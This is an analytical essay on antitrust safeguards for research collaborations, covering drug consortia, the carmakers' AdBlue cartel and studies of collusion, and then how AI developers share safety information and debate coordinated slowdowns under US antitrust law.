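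One possible explanation is that the members have followed the rules. Another is that their projects would have been lawful even with much weaker rules, because comparing blood tests or agreeing on a template for trial protocols gives companies few opportunities to collude. An outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

Small breaches could also have happened without becoming public. If everyone handled the dropped compound well, the only traces would be a line in the minutes, some confidential notes in lawyers' files and perhaps a new scientist on the next call. The companies would have no reason to publicize the incident and generally no legal duty to report it to an antitrust authority.

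A lack of interest in research collaborations is a more plausible explanation than a lack of interest in the drug industry. The Department of Justice has brought criminal cases over the prices of generic drugs, and Teva agreed in 2023 to pay $225 million to resolve one. Buyers of a medicine whose price was fixed have invoices to show what they paid, but if companies quietly drop the same line of research, the patients who might have had a better drug ten years later are unlikely to know about it and could hardly prove that the drug would have worked.

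The projects were probably mostly lawful, with lawyers dealing privately with occasional slips. A consortium could make this easier to check by publishing a few numbers each year, such as how often a chair stopped a discussion, how often someone called counsel, and how many participants it asked a company to replace. It could do this without naming anyone or revealing legal advice. Zeros across hundreds of meetings would probably mean that people were not reporting problems.

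## Which procedures changed what companies did

No known case has tested the drug consortia's rules, so evidence of which ones work has to come from changes in what companies did. A procedure constrains companies if it leads a team to alter or drop a project, a company to withhold or reshape data, or someone to stop a discussion. A signed policy or a full set of minutes shows only that the organizers followed the procedure. The best evidence would be a comparison of the scientists' first draft of a project plan with the version that came out of legal review. Consortia seldom publish first drafts, though, and lawyers' comments on them are usually privileged.

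The drug consortia offer one clear example of a procedure that changed what companies did. The adiponectin team hid which company had supplied which data, even though this made it hard to work out the effect of different doses. The team wouldn't have given up useful information just for show, so the procedure must have affected its work. The Biomarkers Consortium's 2010 rule against validating biomarkers that overlapped with one company's compound is probably a second example, although it isn't known whether the rule ever stopped a proposal. The rest of the evidence comes from other industries, statistics, experiments and the testimony of people who run collaborations.

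### Five German car brands and a tank

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had broken EU competition law by coordinating the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks. AdBlue is a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. According to *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of the Commission's summary, the companies agreed on June 25, 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometers between refills. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 liters per 1,000 kilometers, which meant a tank of 8 to 10 liters for most manufacturers.

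The size of the AdBlue tank limits how well a car can clean its exhaust. A company that wanted to use 1.5 liters per 1,000 kilometers would have needed a 15-liter tank to go 10,000 kilometers between refills. With a 10-liter tank, its customers would have had to refill about every 6,700 kilometers. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could, in some driving conditions, clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they signaled to one another that they would not try to do so.

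The engineers had good reasons to meet. Drivers needed somewhere to buy AdBlue, and a smaller tank saves weight and space. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) describes the decision as the Commission's first against a cartel based solely on a restriction of technical development. The Commission cut every fine by 20 percent because of that novelty, but the total came to €875 million. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had reported the others, avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

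When the news magazine Der Spiegel revealed the talks in 2017, Daimler said it had a substantial compliance program, the German broadcaster DW reported. The companies had also been open about their purpose. According to the BMW Group's *Statement on European Commission's ongoing antitrust proceedings*, the German car industry association explained the plan for smaller tanks at a public conference in Brussels in June 2009, the month of the agreement. A general compliance program and an openly stated purpose were therefore not enough, but the Commission's summary does not describe the meetings' agendas or say whether lawyers attended, so the case can't show that those procedures failed.

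A typical list of forbidden topics would not have helped much, because such lists are built around prices. The Commission noted that the case concerned only technical matters, not prices, costs or quantities. An engineer who knew the list could have sat through the June 25 meeting without hearing a forbidden topic. The drug industry's equivalent would be a team whose members agree not to measure a side effect more thoroughly than regulators require.

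A lawyer at the right meeting might have noticed the problem. Der Spiegel counted more than 1,000 meetings in 60 working groups, which discussed everything from seats to convertible roofs, according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen, Daimler in crisis meetings over cartel claims*. At two hours a meeting and $600 an hour, sending one lawyer to all of them would have cost about $1.2 million, far less than the fines. But in 2009 the Commission had never punished a purely technical agreement of this kind, so even an attentive lawyer might have thought the tank agreement was another harmless standard.

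The Commission learned of the conduct because Daimler, a participant, reported it in December 2015, more than a year after the 1,925-day infringement ended. Volkswagen followed in July 2016.

### What a review could have separated

On the day of the European Commission's decision in *Case AT.40178* (2021), its competition department also sent the companies a letter about the rest of their cooperation. The letter lists eight activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further, with its reasons for each. A good project review in 2009 would have produced something similar.

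The companies could develop a common software platform for dosing AdBlue because each company then set its own data for each car model. They could focus their joint work on liquid systems because each remained free to develop other technology. Joint specifications for parts were acceptable because they set minimum quality and any company could ask for more. A standard filler neck let drivers use any bottle or pump and didn't make the cleaning less effective. The companies could also plan the refilling network together, as long as they anonymized and aggregated the data they shared to estimate demand.

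In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, says that the carmakers' talks were aimed at building an AdBlue refilling network and had no influence on BMW's products, and that the settlement acknowledges only "excessive transparency" about tanks, range and consumption. If the network was the purpose, the companies could have sent their forecasts to an outsider and received only the combined total. The fuel companies would then have known how much AdBlue to stock without any carmaker learning another's plans.

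The Commission agreed with BMW that the companies never introduced uniform tanks and that actual tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed. It treated the agreement as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove any effect on cars or air quality. The case therefore helps explain how technical talks become illegal, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they do.

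Car buyers and dealers in the United States sued over the same facts, without success. In March 2020 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation*, found that they had plausibly alleged agreements on AdBlue. But the judge refused to treat the agreements as illegal per se, because a common technical solution can have benefits, and the plaintiffs had not shown why these agreements were unreasonable. He dismissed the federal claims for good that October (A&O Shearman, *Third Time's Not A Charm*, 2020), and an appeals court declined to revive the dealers' suit a year later (Daily Journal, *Circuit panel won't revive dealers' suit against German carmakers*, 2021). A consortium with members in both Europe and the United States has to plan for the European result.

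The American orders also show that a record of what people said helped the plaintiffs much more than attendance lists alone would have. In 2019 the judge dismissed general claims about working groups and trade associations, partly because the plaintiffs could not say what anyone had agreed at the meetings. The AdBlue allegations got further because they gave dates, places, job titles and direct quotations from the negotiations.

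### Dinners and phone calls in the generic drug cases

The carmakers broke antitrust rules in their technical meetings. In the US litigation over generic drug prices, the formal meetings seem to have mattered mainly because they brought competitors together.

In May 2019 more than 40 states sued Teva and 19 other generic drug makers, alleging that they had fixed prices and divided customers for more than 100 medicines. According to the complaint, sales staff met at trade association conferences and their customers' events, and got to know one another over dinners, drinks and golf. They then allegedly made arrangements by phone and text message, often on the understanding that each company should have its "fair share" of a market. The states allege that Teva raised prices significantly on about 112 drugs in 19 months and colluded with competitors on at least 86 of them.

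These are mostly allegations, and Teva has denied the states' claims. But criminal cases involving far fewer drugs support some of the allegations. Two former Heritage Pharmaceuticals executives pleaded guilty, and seven companies resolved criminal charges with the Department of Justice.

Trade associations generally have antitrust policies, and some of the conferences probably opened with a reminder. But even a perfect policy would have covered only the conference sessions. Participants allegedly made the deals afterwards, in private calls and text messages, where there were no agendas or minutes. If the allegations are true, they also knew that they were fixing prices, so they would have learned nothing from a reminder.

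The useful way for a research consortium to guard against this kind of conduct is to choose different participants. A biostatistician sent in place of a sales director has little opportunity to fix prices informally. She can still reveal a trial's results, so the consortium has to rely on its data rules to prevent that.

### Do research ventures help companies collude?

Prosecuted cases are a biased sample because they include only collaborations that went wrong and got caught. Economists have tried to avoid this bias by studying research ventures that notified the American government under the 1984 statute and its 1993 successor.

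Goeree and Helland (2010), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used a change in enforcement to test whether companies join research ventures partly to collude. In August 1993 the Department of Justice made its leniency policy much more generous, which increased the risk that a member of a cartel would report the others. The change didn't affect the scientific value of working together, so it should have reduced how often companies joined ventures only if some were joining partly to collude.

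Using ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Goeree and Helland estimated that the probability of joining fell by 34 percent among telecommunications companies, 33 percent among makers of computers and semiconductors, and 27 percent among oil refiners. A 34 percent fall would mean, for example, that six or seven companies in every hundred joined a venture instead of ten. A later version, by Helland and Sovinsky, reaches the same conclusion. Goeree and Sovinsky are the same person, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

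The study found that companies joined less often, which is consistent with collusion, but it did not observe any collusion. Other things changed in these industries, such as the 1996 rewrite of American telecommunications law, and statistical controls may not remove their effects. None of the three estimates covers drug companies.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares instead to look for collusion. Suppose the members of a venture together sell 60 percent of a product. If their research cuts costs, they can lower prices and win customers, so their share might rise to 63 percent. If they use the venture to raise prices, some customers will go to outsiders, and their share might fall to 57 percent. A falling share is therefore a sign of collusion. The researchers found this sign in large networks of direct competitors that belonged to several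 ventures at once. Ventures between companies that did not compete appeared to make their members more efficient.

This test can't detect anything if every company in a market belongs to the venture, because the members' combined share is then always 100 percent. It also works only if the researchers separated the effect of joining from companies' reasons for joining. Still, the finding about networks is uncomfortable for drug companies, which often meet in several consortia. Pfizer and AstraZeneca, for example, had scientists on the Biomarkers Consortium's cancer committee in 2010 and were among TransCelerate's founders two years later.

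Each consortium's antitrust counsel reviews only that consortium's projects. Two rival companies might share placebo data in one consortium, recruitment methods in another and laboratory results in a third, and each exchange could look harmless on its own. Only a lawyer who works for one of the companies is in a position to see all three exchanges, so each company should keep a list of every group in which its scientists meet the same competitors.

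Neither study compares ventures that had lawyers or agendas with ventures that did not, so they don't help rank the procedures. But both studies give reason to doubt that a research purpose makes collusion unlikely.

### Restricting talk in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the effect of communication, but they study students instead of companies. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) put participants into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers and paid them according to their profits. Only some groups could chat before setting prices. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, and the gain was largest in the medium-sized ones. A likely reason is that two sellers can often keep prices high without talking, while eight struggle to do so even when they can talk.

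The groups that had been able to chat also kept colluding after the experimenters switched the chat off. Procedures that work by ending a discussion may therefore fail, because participants can keep to an understanding after the conversation stops. It is better to prevent the conversation, for instance by approving the agenda in advance or sending the question to an outside statistician.

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014), Cooper and Kühn let some participants chat freely and had others choose from a limited set of messages. The most effective message was a credible threat to punish anyone who cheated. The limited set included threats of punishment, but credible ones appeared only in free chat. Restricting the channel therefore made collusion harder, even though it did not forbid threats of punishment.

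A consortium can fairly easily limit what companies disclose to each other. If a team needs to know how many samples each company can supply, a form with one box for a number gives people less room to reveal other information than a discussion in which everyone explains their number. Companies should return the form to the project manager, not to the whole team.

*Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?* (Suetens, 2008) reports an experiment that more closely resembles a research consortium. Pairs of participants chose both research spending and prices. Those who could make binding agreements about research colluded more on prices, even though they could make no agreement about prices. Cooperating in one area apparently made it easier to cooperate in the other, and no list of forbidden topics can prevent that.

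The participants in all three experiments wanted higher prices and faced no law against getting them. A scientist who blurts out her company's dose is in a different position because she isn't planning to collude. None of the experiments tested a reminder, an agenda or a supervisor who could interrupt, so they support limiting communication in general more than they support any particular rule.

### What lawyers and managers report

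People who run collaborations know things that outsiders can't measure, but they also have reasons to think well of their own procedures. In September 2020 the Department of Justice and the Patent and Trademark Office held a workshop on collaboration in the life sciences. The transcript, USPTO's *Promoting Innovation in the Life Science Sector and Supporting Pro-Competitive Collaboration* (2020), has one good example of a review that had consequences.

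Makan Delrahim, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described companies that wanted to share information about their capacity to manufacture antibody treatments for COVID-19. They asked for a business review letter, in which the division tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The companies committed not to exchange the prices of their treatments or inputs. Delrahim credited such safeguards with getting medicines to patients sooner without reducing competition.

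This meets the test of data withheld, and unlike in an internal review, the companies made their promise to an agency that could sue them. But Delrahim was praising his own division's program. The companies' lawyers might have left prices out anyway, and he did not indicate that anyone later checked what the companies had exchanged. He also warned that some companies use joint ventures to conceal price-fixing or market allocation, and said these ventures are difficult to distinguish from useful ones.

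Dick Wilder, general counsel of CEPI, which funds vaccine development, explained at the workshop how CEPI makes its partners keep their promises. Its contracts specify what each partner will do with a vaccine, its staff monitor the work closely, and it can obtain rights to the technology if the partner fails to deliver. Wilder was discussing access to vaccines, not antitrust, but a consortium also has to get members to follow its rules. A member that breaks a policy may only have to send a different scientist next time. It has more to lose if the project contract limits how members can use data and includes the right to inspect that use and cut off access.

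### Grading the procedures

Each procedure's grade in the table depends on the evidence that it has changed conduct and on whether there is a plausible way it could. "Unproven" means that the procedure might well work but nobody has shown that it does.

| Procedure | Evidence that it changed conduct | How it could work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | The adiponectin team lost dose information by hiding its sources. The European Commission accepted the sharing of demand data on this condition. | Rivals never receive one another's figures. | Strong |
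| Clean team | Outside statisticians handled the adiponectin data, though nobody has measured how often such teams leak. | People who make commercial decisions never see the data. | Fairly strong |
| Project review | The Biomarkers Consortium ruled out some overlapping biomarkers, and the antibody makers kept prices out of their exchange. | A reviewer changes or refuses a plan before anyone depends on it. | Fairly strong if the reviewer can refuse |
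| Topic list | There is no direct evidence. The carmakers' agreement would have passed a list built around prices. | A scientist recognizes a forbidden subject without legal training. | Moderate if it covers research plans and limits on research, otherwise weak |
| Counsel in the room | There is no well-known example of a lawyer stopping a research discussion. | She interrupts before anyone answers. | Unproven |
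| Agenda | There is no direct evidence. | Someone removes a bad item before the meeting. | Unproven |
| Minutes | Detailed records helped plaintiffs describe the AdBlue agreements, but did not prevent them. | People are careful because others will read the record. | Weak as a constraint, useful as proof |
| Opening statement | There is no direct evidence. | People remember the rule when they need it. | Weak |

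The procedures at the top take effect before a meeting and still work when people are tired, friendly or curious. Those at the bottom work only if a participant remembers a rule at the right moment and acts on it in front of colleagues.

The grades apply to different dangers, however. Aggregation and clean teams protect secrets, but they would not have stopped the carmakers' agreement. Preventing it required a reviewer or a lawyer to ask, for each item, whether every company would remain free to do better. A consortium that spent its whole legal budget on data handling would be well protected against leaks but would have little protection against agreements like the carmakers'.

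A reader could reasonably rate the agenda one grade higher, because it takes little effort and the laboratory results suggest that preventing a conversation works better than stopping it later. It stays at "unproven" because its value depends on whether someone who understands both the science and the law reads it, and many organizations don't require that.

### Does deterrence leave a trace?

Defenders of opening statements can object that this assessment is unfair, because a statement that worked perfectly would leave no evidence. If a scientist hears the statement and decides not to mention her company's dose, nothing goes into the minutes.

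This is a good reason to write "weak" rather than "useless". But the same argument would apply to any ritual, so it can't by itself show that a statement works. To be deterred, a listener must also know which remarks are forbidden, which she can't learn from a general statement, and expect someone to notice if she makes one.

The nearest experimental evidence is discouraging. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) found that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the study, and their main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Among participants who could cheat, those given the moral reminder claimed slightly more correct answers than those given a neutral one, though the difference was small enough to be chance. An antitrust statement is different because it conveys a legal rule with penalties attached, but there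 is still too little evidence that solemn reminders make people behave better.

A consortium could not easily learn from counts of forbidden remarks whether antitrust statements prevent them. Suppose such remarks occur in 2 percent of meetings without a statement and 1 percent of meetings with one. Researchers would need about 2,300 meetings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Ten project teams that each met 24 times a year would take about 19 years to hold them all.

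Testing whether people recognize a problem would be much quicker. The consortium could read half its scientists the standard statement and the other half a statement written for the project, then ask each whether a colleague may answer the BACE question from an unpublished trial. If 50 percent got it right after the standard statement and 70 percent after the specific one, about 90 people in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. Recognizing a problem on paper is easier than speaking up in a meeting, so a bad result would be strong evidence that the statement doesn't work, but a good result would not prove that it does.

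### The cost of too much caution

The opposite complaint is that these procedures work too well and stop useful research. A company's lawyer gets the blame for a project that leads to a fine, but not for a blood test that scientists never developed. She also has to guess how large a fine might be, which makes it easier to advise against a project. BMW set aside about €1.4 billion when the Commission sent its charges in 2019, but was fined about €373 million after the Commission dropped most of them.

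There is little evidence that antitrust caution has stopped much drug research. Contreras and Vertinsky cite a survey that counted 50 significant precompetitive collaborations in the drug and biotechnology industries by 2010, so companies were clearly not too frightened to start them. When the workshop's licensing panel discussed legal uncertainty, Laura Coruzzi of the gene therapy company RegenXBio named the limits on what inventors can patent as the major challenge, though that was a likely answer on a panel about patents. Any survey would also miss projects that lawyers stopped before they began.

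Both the stronger procedures and the rituals have visible drawbacks, including delay. Delrahim told the workshop that a business review letter typically took about nine months. During the pandemic the division committed to answer in seven days, and it had issued three or four letters by the time of the workshop. A nine-month wait could use up a quarter of a three-year project, and the pandemic showed that much of the wait was a matter of priorities.

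When counsel rejects a request, she should also have to suggest what the team could have instead. If the team asks for trial dates, for example, she could offer a total from an outside statistician. The consortium can then count how many requests she refused outright and how many she replaced with a safer version. A lawyer who refuses 20 requests in a year and finds no substitute for any of them is probably obstructing research as well as reducing the members' antitrust risk.

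## How AI developers share safety information now, and under what antitrust rules

The idea of modeling AI safety research on drug consortia is more than ten years old. In *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma*, Gastfriend and Lee (2015) studied eight drug industry collaborations, including the Biomarkers Consortium, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. They concluded that AI safety research was a public good for the industry, much like basic research in biology, and that companies could each spend less on it by pooling money and staff and sharing the results. Ideally, they argued, nobody would hold patents on those results, but if that proved impossible, the joint body should own them and license them to its members. They also urged the Institute to consider prizes as an alternative to research grants.

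They gave antitrust one paragraph, based on a lawyer's advice that people in a joint Alzheimer's project shouldn't also work on their company's own Alzheimer's drugs. Their licensing proposal has an antitrust problem if only members can get a license, a restriction the Biomarkers Consortium's rules forbid. In AI, that restriction would also leave nonmembers' models less safe.

The study quotes a Pfizer executive as saying that the Biomarkers Consortium took at least 18 months to get started. AI developers took at least as long to set up their own body eight years later.

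### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

American technology companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models). Setting up a secure way to share information about AI risks was part of the Forum's job from the start, but the members didn't sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025.

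According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the member firms signed. Sharing is voluntary, stays among the members and covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model unsafe or insecure, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work.
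- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define this scope and set up "necessary legal protections". The companies helped write their own rules, as companies did at the Biomarkers Consortium, but the Forum does not mention any public agency taking part.

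The Forum has published little about how an exchange works. While preparing the agreement, it tried out briefings based on members' publications. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies. That carried little antitrust risk, because Anthropic was making the information public anyway.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, explains that the Forum brings together the teams that build protections against the relevant risks. Companies may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples or figures.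 It plans to admit other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

The brief's only statement on antitrust is that the Forum has built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. It sets out no antitrust rules, so an outsider can't tell whether a lawyer checks a report before it goes out, whether recipients learn which company sent it, or what happens to a company that misuses it. The drug consortia are hardly more open, but they do publish most of their results.

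The three categories also carry different antitrust risks. A jailbreak that works on a released model reveals almost nothing about its developer's plans, but a dangerous capability can reveal a lot. Suppose Company A warns the others that its unreleased model can break into a bank's network without human help, which no released model can do. The others need to know because their own next models may do the same. But they also learn that A has a stronger model coming, and they may change their own launch dates in response. Leaving A's name off the warning might not help much, since only a few of the six members could have built such a model.

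None of the nine permitted uses covers planning a launch, so a rival that changed its schedule because of A's warning would break the agreement. Proving the breach would be as hard as in a drug consortium.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The groups used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to excerpts from the memo in a public comment by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market policy group. Kratsios promised the administration would help companies coordinate against them.

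The Forum's "threats" category seems broad enough to cover distillation through fraudulent accounts. But its May brief, published less than three weeks after the memo, doesn't mention distillation, so the brief doesn't show whether members share information about it under the agreement.

This kind of sharing needs more care than sharing jailbreaks, because it concerns customers. If one developer describes the patterns that exposed the fake accounts, the others can look for the same patterns in their own traffic. If the developers instead agree to refuse service to a named company, they have organized a boycott, and a mistake would cut an honest customer off from most of the leading models at once. The developers also have a commercial reason to stop cheap copies of their products, so a court might be slower to accept safety as the explanation.

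### What the American agencies have said since 2024

In December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies thought the guidelines didn't reflect court rulings since 2000, relied on outdated methods of analysis, and failed to deal with new technologies such as AI. Two FTC commissioners at the time, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Holyoak objected that the agencies had offered no replacement.

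Ferguson later became chairman. In February 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry (docket ATR-2026-0001) into what new guidance should cover. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* lists data sharing and algorithmic pricing among the possible topics but does not mention AI safety.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's comment to the agencies proposes a safe harbor for joint work on AI safety and security. It quotes Anthropic's 2023 request to another agency for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. It is unclear whether frontier developers made the same request in the 2026 inquiry. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, recommended safe harbors for collaboration more generally. He would exclude agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project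 doesn't need.

The Institute's proposal is broader than it needs to be because it would cover "hallucinations", the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. Developers compete to reduce these, so the safe harbor could protect agreements about ordinary product quality, just as one for exhaust cleaning could have protected the German carmakers.

The comment also cites a critic, the lawyer Madhavi Singh, who argued in an April 2026 article that Anthropic's Project Glasswing risked violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Under that project, Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies a preview of its Mythos model to find security flaws. A likely concern with any such arrangement is that companies outside the group have to wait for the same help while their competitors fix their products.

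As of mid-November 2026, the agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on the guidelines. In September, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering updated guidance.

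Two older documents still give some guidance. In 2014 the agencies said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they left that statement in place when they withdrew the 2000 guidelines. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts such sharing from antitrust law. Both documents easily cover a stolen password or an attacker's internet address, but they less clearly cover a jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a virus, because nobody has broken into a computer system.

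### Does antitrust law deter safety research?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes the fullest case that uncertainty about antitrust law does harm. Frontier developers are racing one another, so a company that spends an extra three months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers could reduce safety risks by testing one another's models, reporting accidents to each other and sharing computing power for safety research. But a company that tries this risks an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity. Its managers may decide against a project that a court would have allowed, because a lawful project can still be expensive to defend.

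Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason, and adds that the agencies have limited staff and don't open an investigation merely because competitors work together. He argues that fear of antitrust law discourages these projects, but he offers little direct evidence. He cites Anthropic's request for guidance and a remark in the 2000 guidelines that perceptions of antitrust law could deter useful collaborations, but he does not identify a safety project that a developer abandoned on legal advice.

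The developers' behavior is partly evidence against this. They signed the Forum's agreement after the agencies had withdrawn the guidelines. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the findings. However, each tested only models the other had already released. Felstead sees this as a shortcoming because testing unreleased models could catch problems sooner. Antitrust caution might explain the limit, but so might a wish to keep new models secret from a competitor.

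Felstead proposes that Congress exempt the exchange of information about frontier model risks, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, which would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. He suggests Congress could also extend the statute under which research ventures notify the government, so that it covers temporary safety pauses that are open to review. He expects gridlock to make either change difficult.

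The agencies could act faster by issuing new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research. Restoring the 2000 guidelines would probably not be enough, because few groups of leading developers could meet the guidelines' conditions for avoiding a challenge. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the makers of antibody treatments did during the pandemic. Felstead suggests that developers haven't asked because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more exposed than before.

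That worry looks weaker since Woodward offered a meeting. The Forum's existing exchange would make a good test case because it has a defined scope and has run for more than a year. The department normally publishes its review letters along with the requests, so outsiders would also learn more about the Forum's antitrust rules.

None of the agency remedies gives complete protection. A review letter states only what the department currently intends, and the agencies can withdraw guidelines, as they did in 2024. Neither stops a private lawsuit, although a judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

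### Agreeing on the pace of development

The remedies above apply mostly to sharing technical findings. An agreement to slow down development or delay a release is different because it limits what the companies will make. A company that receives a jailbreak report can still fix its model and launch whenever it likes. If it has promised to wait for its rivals, its customers get the new model later, and no competitor can win them by launching first.

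Felstead illustrates the difference with a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The plan comes in four versions.

| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
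|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. | Low, because the companies have not agreed on anything. |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails. | Considerable. A court could treat the contract as a limit on output and condemn it per se. |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails. | Still significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. |
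| Legal requirement | The companies pause because a law or regulation tells them to. | None, as long as they are only complying with it. |

The shared auditor may be riskier than it looks. The travel agencies in *Eturas* also had no contract with one another, but that alone did not protect those that knew of the discount cap.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "coordinated pacing" of AI development, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also proposed coordination on pace. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one.

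Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. On September 18, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but contend that the companies illegally agreed to slow its development. Their evidence is largely that executives publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal.

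It is doubtful that this amounts to an agreement. An executive who says the industry should slow down has not promised to delay a particular model for a particular length of time. Public statements are also weaker evidence than the private negotiations quoted in the American AdBlue case. The plaintiffs' case would become stronger, though, if several defendants postponed launches soon after talking to one another.

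### Safety as a cover for collusion

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects that the leading companies want rules that keep newcomers out, along with permission to stop competing among themselves. A company that is ahead today has the most to gain if everyone agrees to slow down.

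Ferguson's opponents from the previous administration share much of this skepticism. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, as saying that AI is not exempt from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, whose Antitrust Division helped withdraw the 2000 guidelines, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits legitimate safety work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. In most of the published answers, the experts rejected a formal exemption but welcomed agency guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred to regulate AI directly, and at least one was open to an exemption. The experts are anonymous, so readers can't check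 whether any of them advise AI companies.

One panelist raised the most serious legal obstacle, the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court refused to consider this defense, because under the rule of reason courts judge whether an agreement harms competition, and companies cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would amount to repealing it.

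Companies that exchange jailbreak reports don't need the engineers' argument, because they still compete and each can offer a safer product. Companies that agree to slow down do need it, since the purpose of their pact is to relieve the pressure of competition. The pact could be illegal even if their motives were entirely sincere.

Felstead mentions a possible way around this. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output if the product could not exist without some agreement between competitors. Teams in a sports league, for example, have to agree on rules and a schedule. The comparison to AI is weak because developers have been releasing frontier models for years without agreeing on a pace.

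Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the companies have asked for permission in public, which members of a secret cartel would be unlikely to do. That is some evidence of good faith, but it isn't a defense, and openness did not help the German carmakers. A stronger reply is that a disaster could hurt people who never bought the product and had no say in the risk, and competition for customers does little to protect them. That is a good reason for Congress to require pauses or permit them under supervision, but a court applying the current Sherman Act would probably not accept it from the companies.

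Developers therefore already have considerable room for technical work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But the same people may discuss technical findings and release plans in one meeting. Six companies that have just heard about a dangerous new capability will naturally ask one another what they plan to do about their next release.

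## Adapting the procedures to a joint AI safety project

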